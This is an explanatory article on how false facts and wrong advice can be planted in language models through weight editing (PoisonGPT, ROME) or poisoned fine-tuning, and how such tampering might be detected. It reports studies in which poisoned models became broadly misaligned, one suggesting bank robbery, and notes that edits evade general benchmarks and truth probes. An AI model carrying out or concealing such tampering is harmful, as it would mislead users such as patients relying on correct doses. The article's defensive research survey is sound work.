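In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin of the company Mithril Security showed that a model file can hide a false fact. *PoisonGPT* describes how they altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin instead of Neil Armstrong when a user asked who first set foot on the moon. They uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under a name one letter short of EleutherAI's.

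The alteration changed only numbers in the model's weights, so the file held no malicious code for a scanner to find. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic and harmless statements about groups of people, the original and altered models differed by 0.1% in accuracy. That is weaker evidence of stealth than it sounds, because ToxiGen, the only benchmark the researchers report, doesn't test knowledge of the moon landings.

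People downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). Huynh told Vice that those who downloaded it probably knew it had been altered and wanted to study it. The demonstration shows that a public hub could host an altered model, but not that the model misled anyone.

### Harmful edits and general test scores

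Stronger evidence comes from *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed study of knowledge editing, which changes single facts in a model without retraining it. One edit made a model falsely answer "microchips" when asked what vaccines contain.

The edits didn't always work. After being edited with ROME, the published method used to make PoisonGPT, Llama 3 8B gave the false answer to 90% of standard questions about common knowledge and 70% of paraphrased ones. For specialist falsehoods in fields such as medicine and chemistry, the figures were 52% and 47%.

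The researchers then tested the model's general abilities. The table gives accuracy before editing and the average after each of five single edits with ROME.

| Llama 3 8B | Yes-no questions | Search questions | Maths | Sentence logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.4% | 35.8% | 99.6% | 85.0% |
| One false fact added | 61.1% | 35.2% | 99.6% | 85.0% |
| One mistake corrected | 59.9% | 35.9% | 99.4% | 84.8% |

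Adding a false fact barely changed the scores, and correcting a mistake lowered the yes-no score slightly more. A hub that set a minimum score would have treated all three versions alike. (The maths scores look too high for a model of this size and need checking, but the comparison between rows may still hold.)

Tests on topics closer to an edit can reveal more. When Chen and colleagues planted a single biased sentence about gender in a model, the share of its answers that were biased rose from 63.8% to 86.4% on gender questions and from 29.6% to 51.1% on race questions. A bias benchmark would easily have detected that change.

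Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *EditRisk-Bench*, also conclude that malicious edits largely preserve general ability. But ROME scored only 41.7% on Llama 3 8B for locality, which measures how well an edit leaves other facts unchanged. The locality questions probably concern facts closely related to the edited one, where damage is more likely. A tester who suspects that one fact has been altered should therefore also ask about related facts.

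### Random and targeted questions

Suppose a tester could ask a model any of 100,000 questions, and an attacker has altered the answer to one of them. If the tester picks 1,000 at random without repeats, the chance of including the altered one is 1,000 / 100,000, or 1%. For a 50% chance, the tester would need to ask 50,000 questions.

Even if the altered question comes up, one more wrong answer in 1,000 lowers the score by only 0.1 percentage points, which looks like ordinary variation.

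Broader falsehoods are easier to find. If the alteration affected 100 of the 100,000 questions, the same test would include at least one of them about 63% of the time. The tester would still need to recognise the wrong answer as more than an ordinary mistake. Standard medical benchmarks similarly failed to reveal the poisoning when Alber and colleagues used them on models trained on poisoned data.

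A health company can do better by listing the facts that could hurt someone if the model got them wrong, then testing each one. Asking for the dose of 500 medicines in four wordings each would take 2,000 questions. The company needs only chat access to the model and a reliable table of doses. The different wordings matter because, as the editing results show, a planted answer may appear with one wording and not another.

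The company should also ask the model about the consequences of each fact. An edited model might give the daily limit of paracetamol as 8 g, when the limit is 4 g, but still say that an adult may take at most eight 500 mg tablets a day. Those answers conflict, so the company would know at least one is wrong even without a dose table. After Mao and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B with ROME, it gave the planted answer in 99.1% of direct tests but scored 58.4% on portability, which measures whether an edit carries over to related questions.

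### Hashes and signatures

If a developer publishes the hash of its model file, a company can compare it with the hash of its own download. Changing even one of the model's numbers would change the hash. This check would have exposed PoisonGPT to anyone who compared its hash with that of EleutherAI's original. The check requires the file and a hash from a trusted source, but no test questions or medical knowledge.

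A digital signature adds evidence of who published the file. But an impostor can sign an altered model under their own name, so the company must also check that the signer is the publisher it expects. Legitimate changes can cause hash mismatches too, such as compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware or training it further on a company's own documents.

A matching hash shows that the company has the developer's version, but neither that nor a valid signature shows that what the model learned is true.

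Huynh and Hardouin want a stronger record in the form of a cryptographic proof that ties a model's weights to a particular dataset and training program. They argue that outsiders can't verify this link by retraining the model, because randomness in the hardware and software leads to different weights, and large models cost too much to retrain. Their company was developing a product to supply such proofs, so it had a commercial interest in the argument. A Hugging Face spokesperson told Vice that the demonstration served as an advertisement, but agreed that the provenance of models and data is a key issue. Even with such a proof, someone would still have to find the wrong dose in the dataset.

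### Comparing a model with a trusted one

A company that has both the suspect model and a trusted earlier version can subtract one set of weights from the other. An edit to a single fact usually changes only one layer or a few neighbouring layers. Ordinary further training changes many more weights, so the subtraction shows that the models differ but not what the new one learned.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare activations instead. They studied fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Their method has three steps:

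1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and record the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences at each of the five positions.
3. Translate each average difference into related words, and also add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes.

The results were often related to the fine-tuning, even though the web text was not. A model trained on false facts about baking produced words such as "culinary", and one trained on risky financial advice answered a request for a joke with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

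The researchers gave these clues to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. Twenty of the models had been trained on false facts and six on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The table shows how often the agent identified the general aim of the training and how often it also got most of the details right.

| What the agent could use | General aim | Details |
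|---|---|---|
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

For a model trained on false facts, an agent only had to identify the topic to be counted as finding the general aim. It could therefore succeed by reporting that someone had trained the model on painkiller doses, even if it didn't discover that one dose was wrong. The company could then use targeted questions on that topic.

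The clues are also weaker when the training data is more varied. When Minder and colleagues mixed the false documents with an equal amount of ordinary web text, no agent's average grade rose above the level for naming the topic, even though two of the three models tested still learned the false facts nearly as well. Broad fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace. The method therefore works best on narrow training, and it needs the weights of both the original and the fine-tuned model.

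### Detecting edits in the weights alone

If the company has no trusted version, it can check the suspect model for signs of editing. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read out planted answers from edited weights. They inserted the edited weights into the model, gave it a fixed meaningless input, and adjusted its other weights until it output the planted answer. After 600 training examples, it output the correct answer for 88–99% of new edits, depending on the model and the editing method. The figure was 97.6% for GPT-J edited with ROME, the model and method used for PoisonGPT.

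This would reveal "Yuri Gagarin" but not the question about the moon. If the planted falsehood were a dose, it might reveal "8 g" without naming the drug, so the company would still have to search for the affected question.

Another of their methods removes edits. Any table of weights *W* can be written as a sum of simpler tables, ordered from the strongest to the weakest:

*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …, where σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

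Each σ is the strength of its term, and each *u* and *v* is a list of numbers. An edit has to outweigh the original fact, so it tends to appear in the strongest terms. Deleting up to 15 of these terms restored the original output in as many as 94% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and 63% for Qwen2.5 7B.

The same deletions can help show whether anyone edited the model. Youssef and colleagues deleted from 0 to 15 terms in turn and counted how many different continuations the model gave for unrelated text. Edited versions of GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different continuations, compared with 1.37 for the unedited version. The gap was smaller for Llama 3, at 1.84 compared with 1.36. These averages don't show how many unedited models a threshold on this count would wrongly flag.

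*One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) found that such edits suppress the original fact instead of erasing it. In one example, an edit changes a model's answer about which element Marie Curie discovered from radium to krypton. The researchers looked for one set of weights that would undo many different edits when switched off. Switching off between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the edited layer reversed 68–82% of the edits they hadn't used to choose the set. A company could perhaps ask its dose questions with those weights on and then off, and check every answer that changed.

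The same study suggests that uncertainty scores would miss these edits, because the model gave planted falsehoods a much higher probability than facts it had learned normally. In GPT-2 XL, the correct answer had an average probability of 0.045 before editing with ROME, and the planted answer had an average of 0.87 afterwards.

All of these methods require access to the weights. Reading out planted answers and finding the shared set of weights also require examples of edits made with a known method, though deleting the strongest terms does not. An attacker who used a different editing method might leave different signs, and a falsehood learned in ordinary training has no single edited layer to find.

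### Training on wrong advice

A developer who has the training data can screen it before using it, but how well this works depends on the content. Code analysis can find many known weaknesses in programming examples, such as a database query built from unchecked user input, but not a wrong drug dose, a misstated legal deadline or a bad investment tip. If 6,000 answers contain ten claims each, the developer has 60,000 claims to check, and the fact-checking systems described earlier accepted more than a third of unsupported claims.

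Fine-tuning a model on insecure code or wrong advice can lead to harmful behaviour on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers. One set contained insecure code, and others contained wrong advice on subjects including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. All of the sets caused emergent misalignment. For example, after training on wrong car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

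Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Subtle errors are also harder for people to catch when they screen data by eye, since a plausible wrong dose is much less noticeable than advice never to see a doctor.

Wang and colleagues tested how much wrong data it takes to cause misalignment by keeping the set at 6,000 answers and varying the share of wrong ones. They measured misalignment with 44 prompts, such as one asking what the model would do if it ruled the world. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers contained subtly wrong health advice, or when 75% contained insecure code. They warn that these aren't minimum amounts, because other researchers have changed models' behaviour with much less poisoned data.

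The problem showed up in the model's activations before it showed up in the behavioural test. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning. The most important one responds to speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning answers (300 of 6,000) were wrong, while the behavioural test still showed 0% misalignment. It also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one.

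But the behavioural test measured malicious or unethical answers, not medical accuracy. A model that scored 0% might already have been giving wrong doses, and targeted medical questions might have revealed this as early as the feature did.

The feature doesn't detect falsehoods either. Artificially increasing it made the model recommend more illegal actions but didn't lead to more factual errors. A different feature, linked to sarcasm and satire, did cause factual errors. A single mistaken dose in otherwise good training data would probably affect neither feature. The method also requires activations from before and after the fine-tuning, which outside users of a closed model don't have.

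Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models, so the result isn't limited to GPT-4o. Increasing a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously aligned models. They also searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which a filter for false medical claims isn't designed to remove.

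Repairing the broad misbehaviour may leave the original errors in place. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and gave it 35 further training steps on correct health advice, which cut its misalignment score to 0.5%. Retraining on secure code instead cut the score to 0.1%. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. A developer who repaired a medical model with unrelated data could remove the visible warning signs but leave some of the wrong doses.

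### How firmly an implanted fact takes hold

Questioning a model works best if a planted fact is easy to dislodge. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this with 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They compared three ways of planting each fact: stating it in the prompt, editing the weights directly, and fine-tuning on thousands of synthetic documents, such as articles and textbooks, that treated it as true.

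Direct edits were shallow and often failed to carry over to related tasks. Facts stated in the prompt did carry over, but the model tended to abandon them when challenged. Facts learned from synthetic documents usually carried over and held up when challenged. The model used them in practical work, such as writing code for a smart oven.

The researchers put these facts under several kinds of pressure:

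- They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. This reduced its use of the false facts only slightly.
- They had another model argue against the fact over four turns. The trained model usually kept to it and often argued back.
- They made a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, think for longer before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens. This made almost no difference.

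A model's check of its own answer is weak evidence that the answer is right, though the model may still identify a falsehood that contradicts basic knowledge. One model, trained to output the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law rather than an inverse square law, used the false law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Testing the same fact in different kinds of task can expose such conflicts.

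Slocum and colleagues also trained standard truth probes on general knowledge and applied them to the implanted facts. Except for the most absurd facts, the probes mostly classified the false version as true and the true version as false. A company using such a probe to check its health assistant could therefore see the false dose that someone had planted classified as true.

A stricter test worked better. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts they hadn't implanted, and trained probes to separate true from false. They tested each fact with a probe trained on the other 59. The probes caught most of the false facts, but missed the most plausible of those the model had learned from synthetic documents. They missed every false fact about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about recent events before that cutoff.

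Those misses are worrying for specialist content, because a false claim about a changed tax threshold or a new drug's dose would also be plausible and have little older text to contradict it. The stricter probes were also trained on implanted facts that the researchers had already labelled. A company inspecting someone else's model wouldn't know which facts to label.

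## How far an automatic flag can be trusted

When a probe, a search or a dose table flags a claim, the company has to decide whether to delete it, send it to a pharmacist or ignore it. The choice depends on how likely the flag is to be right, which depends on the material being checked as well as the detector.

### One detector, two uses

Suppose a detector flags 70% of false claims and 10% of true ones. A company runs it on 1,000 claims from a file that pharmacists have already reviewed, of which 20 are false, and on 1,000 claims from a model's first drafts, of which 200 are false.

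| | Reviewed file | First drafts |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 20 | 200 |
| False claims flagged | 14 | 140 |
| True claims flagged | 98 | 80 |
| Precision | 12.5% | 64% |
| False claims among those not flagged | 6 of 888 | 60 of 780 |

With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the general formula is

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Sending flags to an editor makes sense for the drafts, where nearly two in three flags are correct. Deleting flagged claims from the reviewed file would remove seven true claims for every false one. To reach even 50% precision on the reviewed file with the same recall, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 1.4%.

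Many benchmarks contain equal numbers of true and false items. On such a set, this detector would have a precision of 87.5%, but that figure is a poor guide to how it would perform on the reviewed file.

Blocking whole answers is even harder because one false flag can block a correct answer. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags at least one claim in an answer with 25 true claims is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

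### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique for choosing a threshold from labelled examples so that the error rate stays below a chosen level. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied it to the claims in a model's answers. In their method, a higher score means that a claim is more likely to be true, and the system deletes claims that score too low. It works roughly like this:

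1. Have the model answer *n* questions, split the answers into claims, and label each claim true or false. This is the calibration set.
2. Score every claim, for example by counting how often it recurs in five more answers to the same question.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that removes all its false claims.
4. Sort these *n* thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable error rate.
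5. Delete every claim in a new answer that doesn't score above that threshold.

Suppose nine calibration answers need thresholds of 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.35, 0.41, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.90, and the company accepts an error rate of 20%. Then (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, so it uses the eighth threshold, 0.62. A new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, which is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case 0.62 is high enough. This gives the guarantee:

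P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, because the threshold then rises until little of the answer is left. An empty answer counts as a success, since it contains no false claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. For short biographies, removing roughly half of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% (30% in the paper's introduction) to about 80%. For maths problems, removing about 10% of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points.

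The guarantee holds on average over all questions. If 90% of a company's questions concern common drugs and 10% concern rare ones, success rates of 95% and 45% would still average 90%. The guarantee also depends on what the labellers count as true, so any errors in their reference carry over.

### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The ranking argument works only if the new answer is exchangeable with the calibration answers, meaning that swapping it with one of them wouldn't change the probabilities. A company can break this condition by switching models or attracting users who ask about different drugs.

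Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to answers by the small model Qwen3-4B. The share of answers without a false claim could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest on maths. Some scoring methods still met the target, but they deleted many more true claims and didn't meet it consistently with other models.

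The researchers also replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones. Factuality fell sharply as the replaced share rose from 10% to 50%. Putting the same share of false claims in the calibration set restored the guarantee, but many more answers were empty. When 10% of claims were replaced in the calibration set and 25% in the new answers, factuality stayed well below the target. This is a serious problem for detecting planted errors, because a saboteur can choose a share the company didn't calibrate for.

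Smaller shifts may do less damage. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested hallucination detection when the mix of subjects changed and found that the standard method roughly met its target recall, though its results varied more than those of a version that adapts to the mix. A company can reduce the risk by regularly labelling a fresh sample of its own answers and using it to set the threshold again.

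### Combining checks

Two checks that each miss 30% of false claims will together miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3) if their errors are independent. The table shows this calculation for the reviewed file, assuming each check also flags 10% of true claims.

| Rule | False claims missed | True claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 30% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Flag if either check objects | 9% | 19% | 8.9% |
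| Flag only if both object | 51% | 1% | 50% |

Flagging a claim when either check rejects it suits a company that must not miss a dangerous dose, while requiring both to reject it suits one with little time for review. If the two checks make exactly the same mistakes, both rules perform like a single check. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the first rule would miss 19.5% of false claims, compared with 9% if the misses were uncorrelated.

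Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where chance would give 33%. On the other, which had more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, where chance would give 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and designs.

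These figures help estimate how often a second model would expose an error. It misses one only if it gives the same wrong answer. If it is wrong on half of the first model's errors and repeats the first model's answer in 60% of those cases, it will miss 30% of the errors. By comparison, Tan and colleagues' overlap of 9.6% covered only errors that both models repeated consistently.

Newer evidence comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote can't show which one.

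The researchers conclude that consensus won't improve reliability. That seems too strong, because their vote gave the weakest models as much weight as the best. A vote among only the four strongest models might do better, although those four also gave the most similar answers.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It cites earlier work in which the correlation between people's errors was usually 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasts aren't factual claims, though, and an event that surprises everyone pushes all the errors in the same direction.

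Combining checks should help most when they rely on different evidence. For example, a typing error in a dose table for paracetamol is unlikely to match a mistake a language model learned in training. The cardiology audit suggested that running one model with several searches adds less.

### Reviewers who correct flags and reviewers who defer

A pharmacist who receives the 112 flags from the reviewed file can accept them without checking, which is called automation bias. The detector studies described so far mostly measure whether flags are right, not whether reviewers overrule the wrong ones, so a company needs to measure that itself.

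Suppose, as an invented example, that a pharmacist reviews 112 flagged claims, of which 14 are real errors and 98 are true, and that she judges 95% of claims correctly when she checks them. If she checks all 112, she will confirm about 13 of the real errors and wrongly confirm about 5 true claims as errors. If she accepts half of the flags unchecked, she will wrongly confirm about 51 true claims, and the share of confirmed errors that are real will fall from 73% to 21%.

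False alarms also use up her time. At five minutes per flag, she spends 40 minutes per real error found in the reviewed file, but only about 8 minutes in the first drafts. She may assume that claims without a flag are correct, which would leave the 6 missed errors in place.

The company could measure how much the reviewer defers to the detector by mixing in claims that the company already knows to be true or false, and deliberately flagging some of them wrongly. It could also have her judge a sample of claims before she sees the detector's result.

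Careful reviewers make mistakes too. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their own data because they found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. Manrique and colleagues put every question through several stages of review and edited 93% of those they kept, but one tax question still had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

Across the 15 models in that study, those whose written answers addressed the question more directly tended to be less correct (a rank correlation of −0.46). A reviewer without legal training could easily mistake a direct answer for a correct one.

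### What the benchmarks measure

A company choosing a detector will probably start from published scores, which often measure different things. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers on hallucination from five leading conferences. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and 23% treated detecting it as a separate task from estimating uncertainty. Of the 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so.

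Researchers re-evaluated existing detection methods on two language models and found that the detectors flagged expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors. Such a detector would be more likely to flag "I'm not sure, but perhaps 8 g" than a plain "8 g", although both are wrong and the second gives the user no warning.

The word "confabulation" has opposite meanings in this literature. Farquhar and colleagues use it for wrong answers that vary from one sample to the next. Kim, Gal and colleagues use it for confident errors that persist however the question is worded. Semantic entropy tends to miss these persistent errors. A claim that a method detects confabulations is therefore unclear unless it defines the term.

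Scoring rules also affect how accurate a detector appears. Some benchmarks require a detector to mark the exact words that are wrong. Belikova and Rykov give an example of one prediction that scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference marks characters, words, entities or sentences and on the metric used with each. They propose a measure that gives full credit when the marked text lies inside the reference passage. But marking a single character in each passage also earns a perfect score, so they recommend using the measure only alongside others.

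In other benchmarks, an answer counts as wrong if it shares too few words with a reference answer, often as measured by ROUGE. The false sentence "A healthy adult may take 8 g a day" shares eight of its nine words with the correct version, which says 4 g. The correct answer "eight 500 mg tablets" shares none with the reference "4 g".

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-evaluated detectors using a language model judge that had been checked against human judgements. Performance dropped steeply for all the methods, so scoring answers by their word overlap with a reference had made the detectors look better than they were. Answer length alone could also perform as well as complex detectors, perhaps because long answers share a smaller proportion of their words with a short reference. A new detector should therefore at least outperform answer length.

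Language-model judges are also biased. In the leaderboard study, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked an answer as correct whenever they shared its mistake. A detector tested against a judge's labels can therefore lose points for catching an error that the judge also makes.

### Errors that people make

Most of these benchmarks contain errors made by language models, but a person may have written the company's medicines file. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, studied 234 corrections published by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. In 49 of them, the writer had chosen the wrong Japanese character for a sound, written a number with the wrong number of digits, or used the wrong unit or period. The researchers found only one such error among 620 hallucinated answers from two benchmarks.

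A detector could therefore score well on the usual benchmarks without meeting a single mistake like writing 8 g for eight tablets.

The researchers then planted similar errors in newspaper articles and asked GPT-5.4 to mark the wrong words without looking anything up. Its F1 was 52.0%, with 78.7% precision and 38.8% recall. On 147 real corrections, its F1 was only 16.9%. The real errors were probably harder to spot because they had got past the newspaper's editors.

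The precision of 78.7% also depends on the base rate. The researchers planted errors in 1,100 of the 1,200 test articles, a much higher share than in a real newspaper. The model did relatively well on wrong units and digits, which often produce absurd values, such as 635 g for the heaviest person on record, but a daily dose of 8 g isn't obviously absurd.

### A theorem about automatic detection

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether a detector could work even with unlimited time and computing power. Their setting has a list of possible worlds, each of which determines which statements are true. The detector knows the list but not which world is real. It sees the real world's true statements one at a time, in any order, and can check whether the language model would output a given statement. After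 some finite time, it must settle on the right verdict about whether the model ever outputs anything false.

"(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models" proves that a detector trained only on true statements can tell whether a model's outputs include false ones only if it could also work out from those statements which of the possible worlds is real. Earlier results by Gold and Angluin show that working this out is impossible for most collections of possible worlds.

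An invented example shows why. Suppose a medicine stays safe for an unknown number of days after opening, possibly forever, and a model says it is safe on every day. Someone shows the detector "safe on day 1" over and over. The detector would see the same thing if the medicine expired after day 1, so to be right in that case it must eventually call the model wrong. The person then repeats "safe on day 2" until the detector calls the model wrong again, and does the same for each later day. If this goes on forever, every day is safe and the model is right, but the detector has called it wrong infinitely many times and so never settles on the right verdict.

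(The paper's own example, in which each world consists of the multiples of some number, looks like a slip. The greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually identifies the world, so detection is possible there. The theorem doesn't depend on the example.)

Karbasi and colleagues showed that detection is always possible in their setting if the detector eventually sees every statement with a correct label, because it only has to check whether the model outputs any statement labelled false. For example, the single labelled statement "safe on day 31: false" would prove the model wrong. The proof doesn't establish how many labels this takes, and it doesn't cover wrong labels, which also cause problems when training real probes.

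The impossibility theorem doesn't rule out useful detection in a narrow domain. If a complete and correct table lists the maximum doses of 500 drugs, any other maximum for those drugs is false, so the table effectively provides the labelled errors. The theorem also concerns a final verdict on everything a model might output, so it doesn't prevent a detector from catching 70% of false claims. The positive result doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on a few hundred labelled errors will recognise new ones.

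### Claims without a single answer

Karbasi and colleagues assume that every statement is either true or false, but acknowledge that real statements may not be so clear-cut. For example, one question in the Colombian benchmark is about when criminal law begins to protect life. None of the 15 models chose the answer marked correct, which the researchers attribute to contested doctrine. A detector with the same answer key would flag the rival view as false, even though some lawyers hold it. Some errors that models appear to share may therefore be disagreements with the key.

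A label for conflicting evidence, like the one in AVeriTeC, suits a disputed claim better than "refuted". A checker can also test a narrower claim. There may be no agreed answer on whether protection begins at a certain point, but there usually is one on whether a particular court or textbook says it does.

Automatic flags can also fail when the rules change, because an answer that was once correct may now be wrong. Only 1 of the 15 models correctly answered a question about job protection that depended on a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling, which the researchers say came after the models' training data. A majority vote among the models would have rejected the correct answer. A conformal threshold can also fail after a ruling, because claims labelled true before it may now be false.

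Belikova and Rykov define factual correctness relative to a record of the world at a particular time. If a flag includes the record's date, a reviewer can check whether the answer is wrong or the record is out of date.
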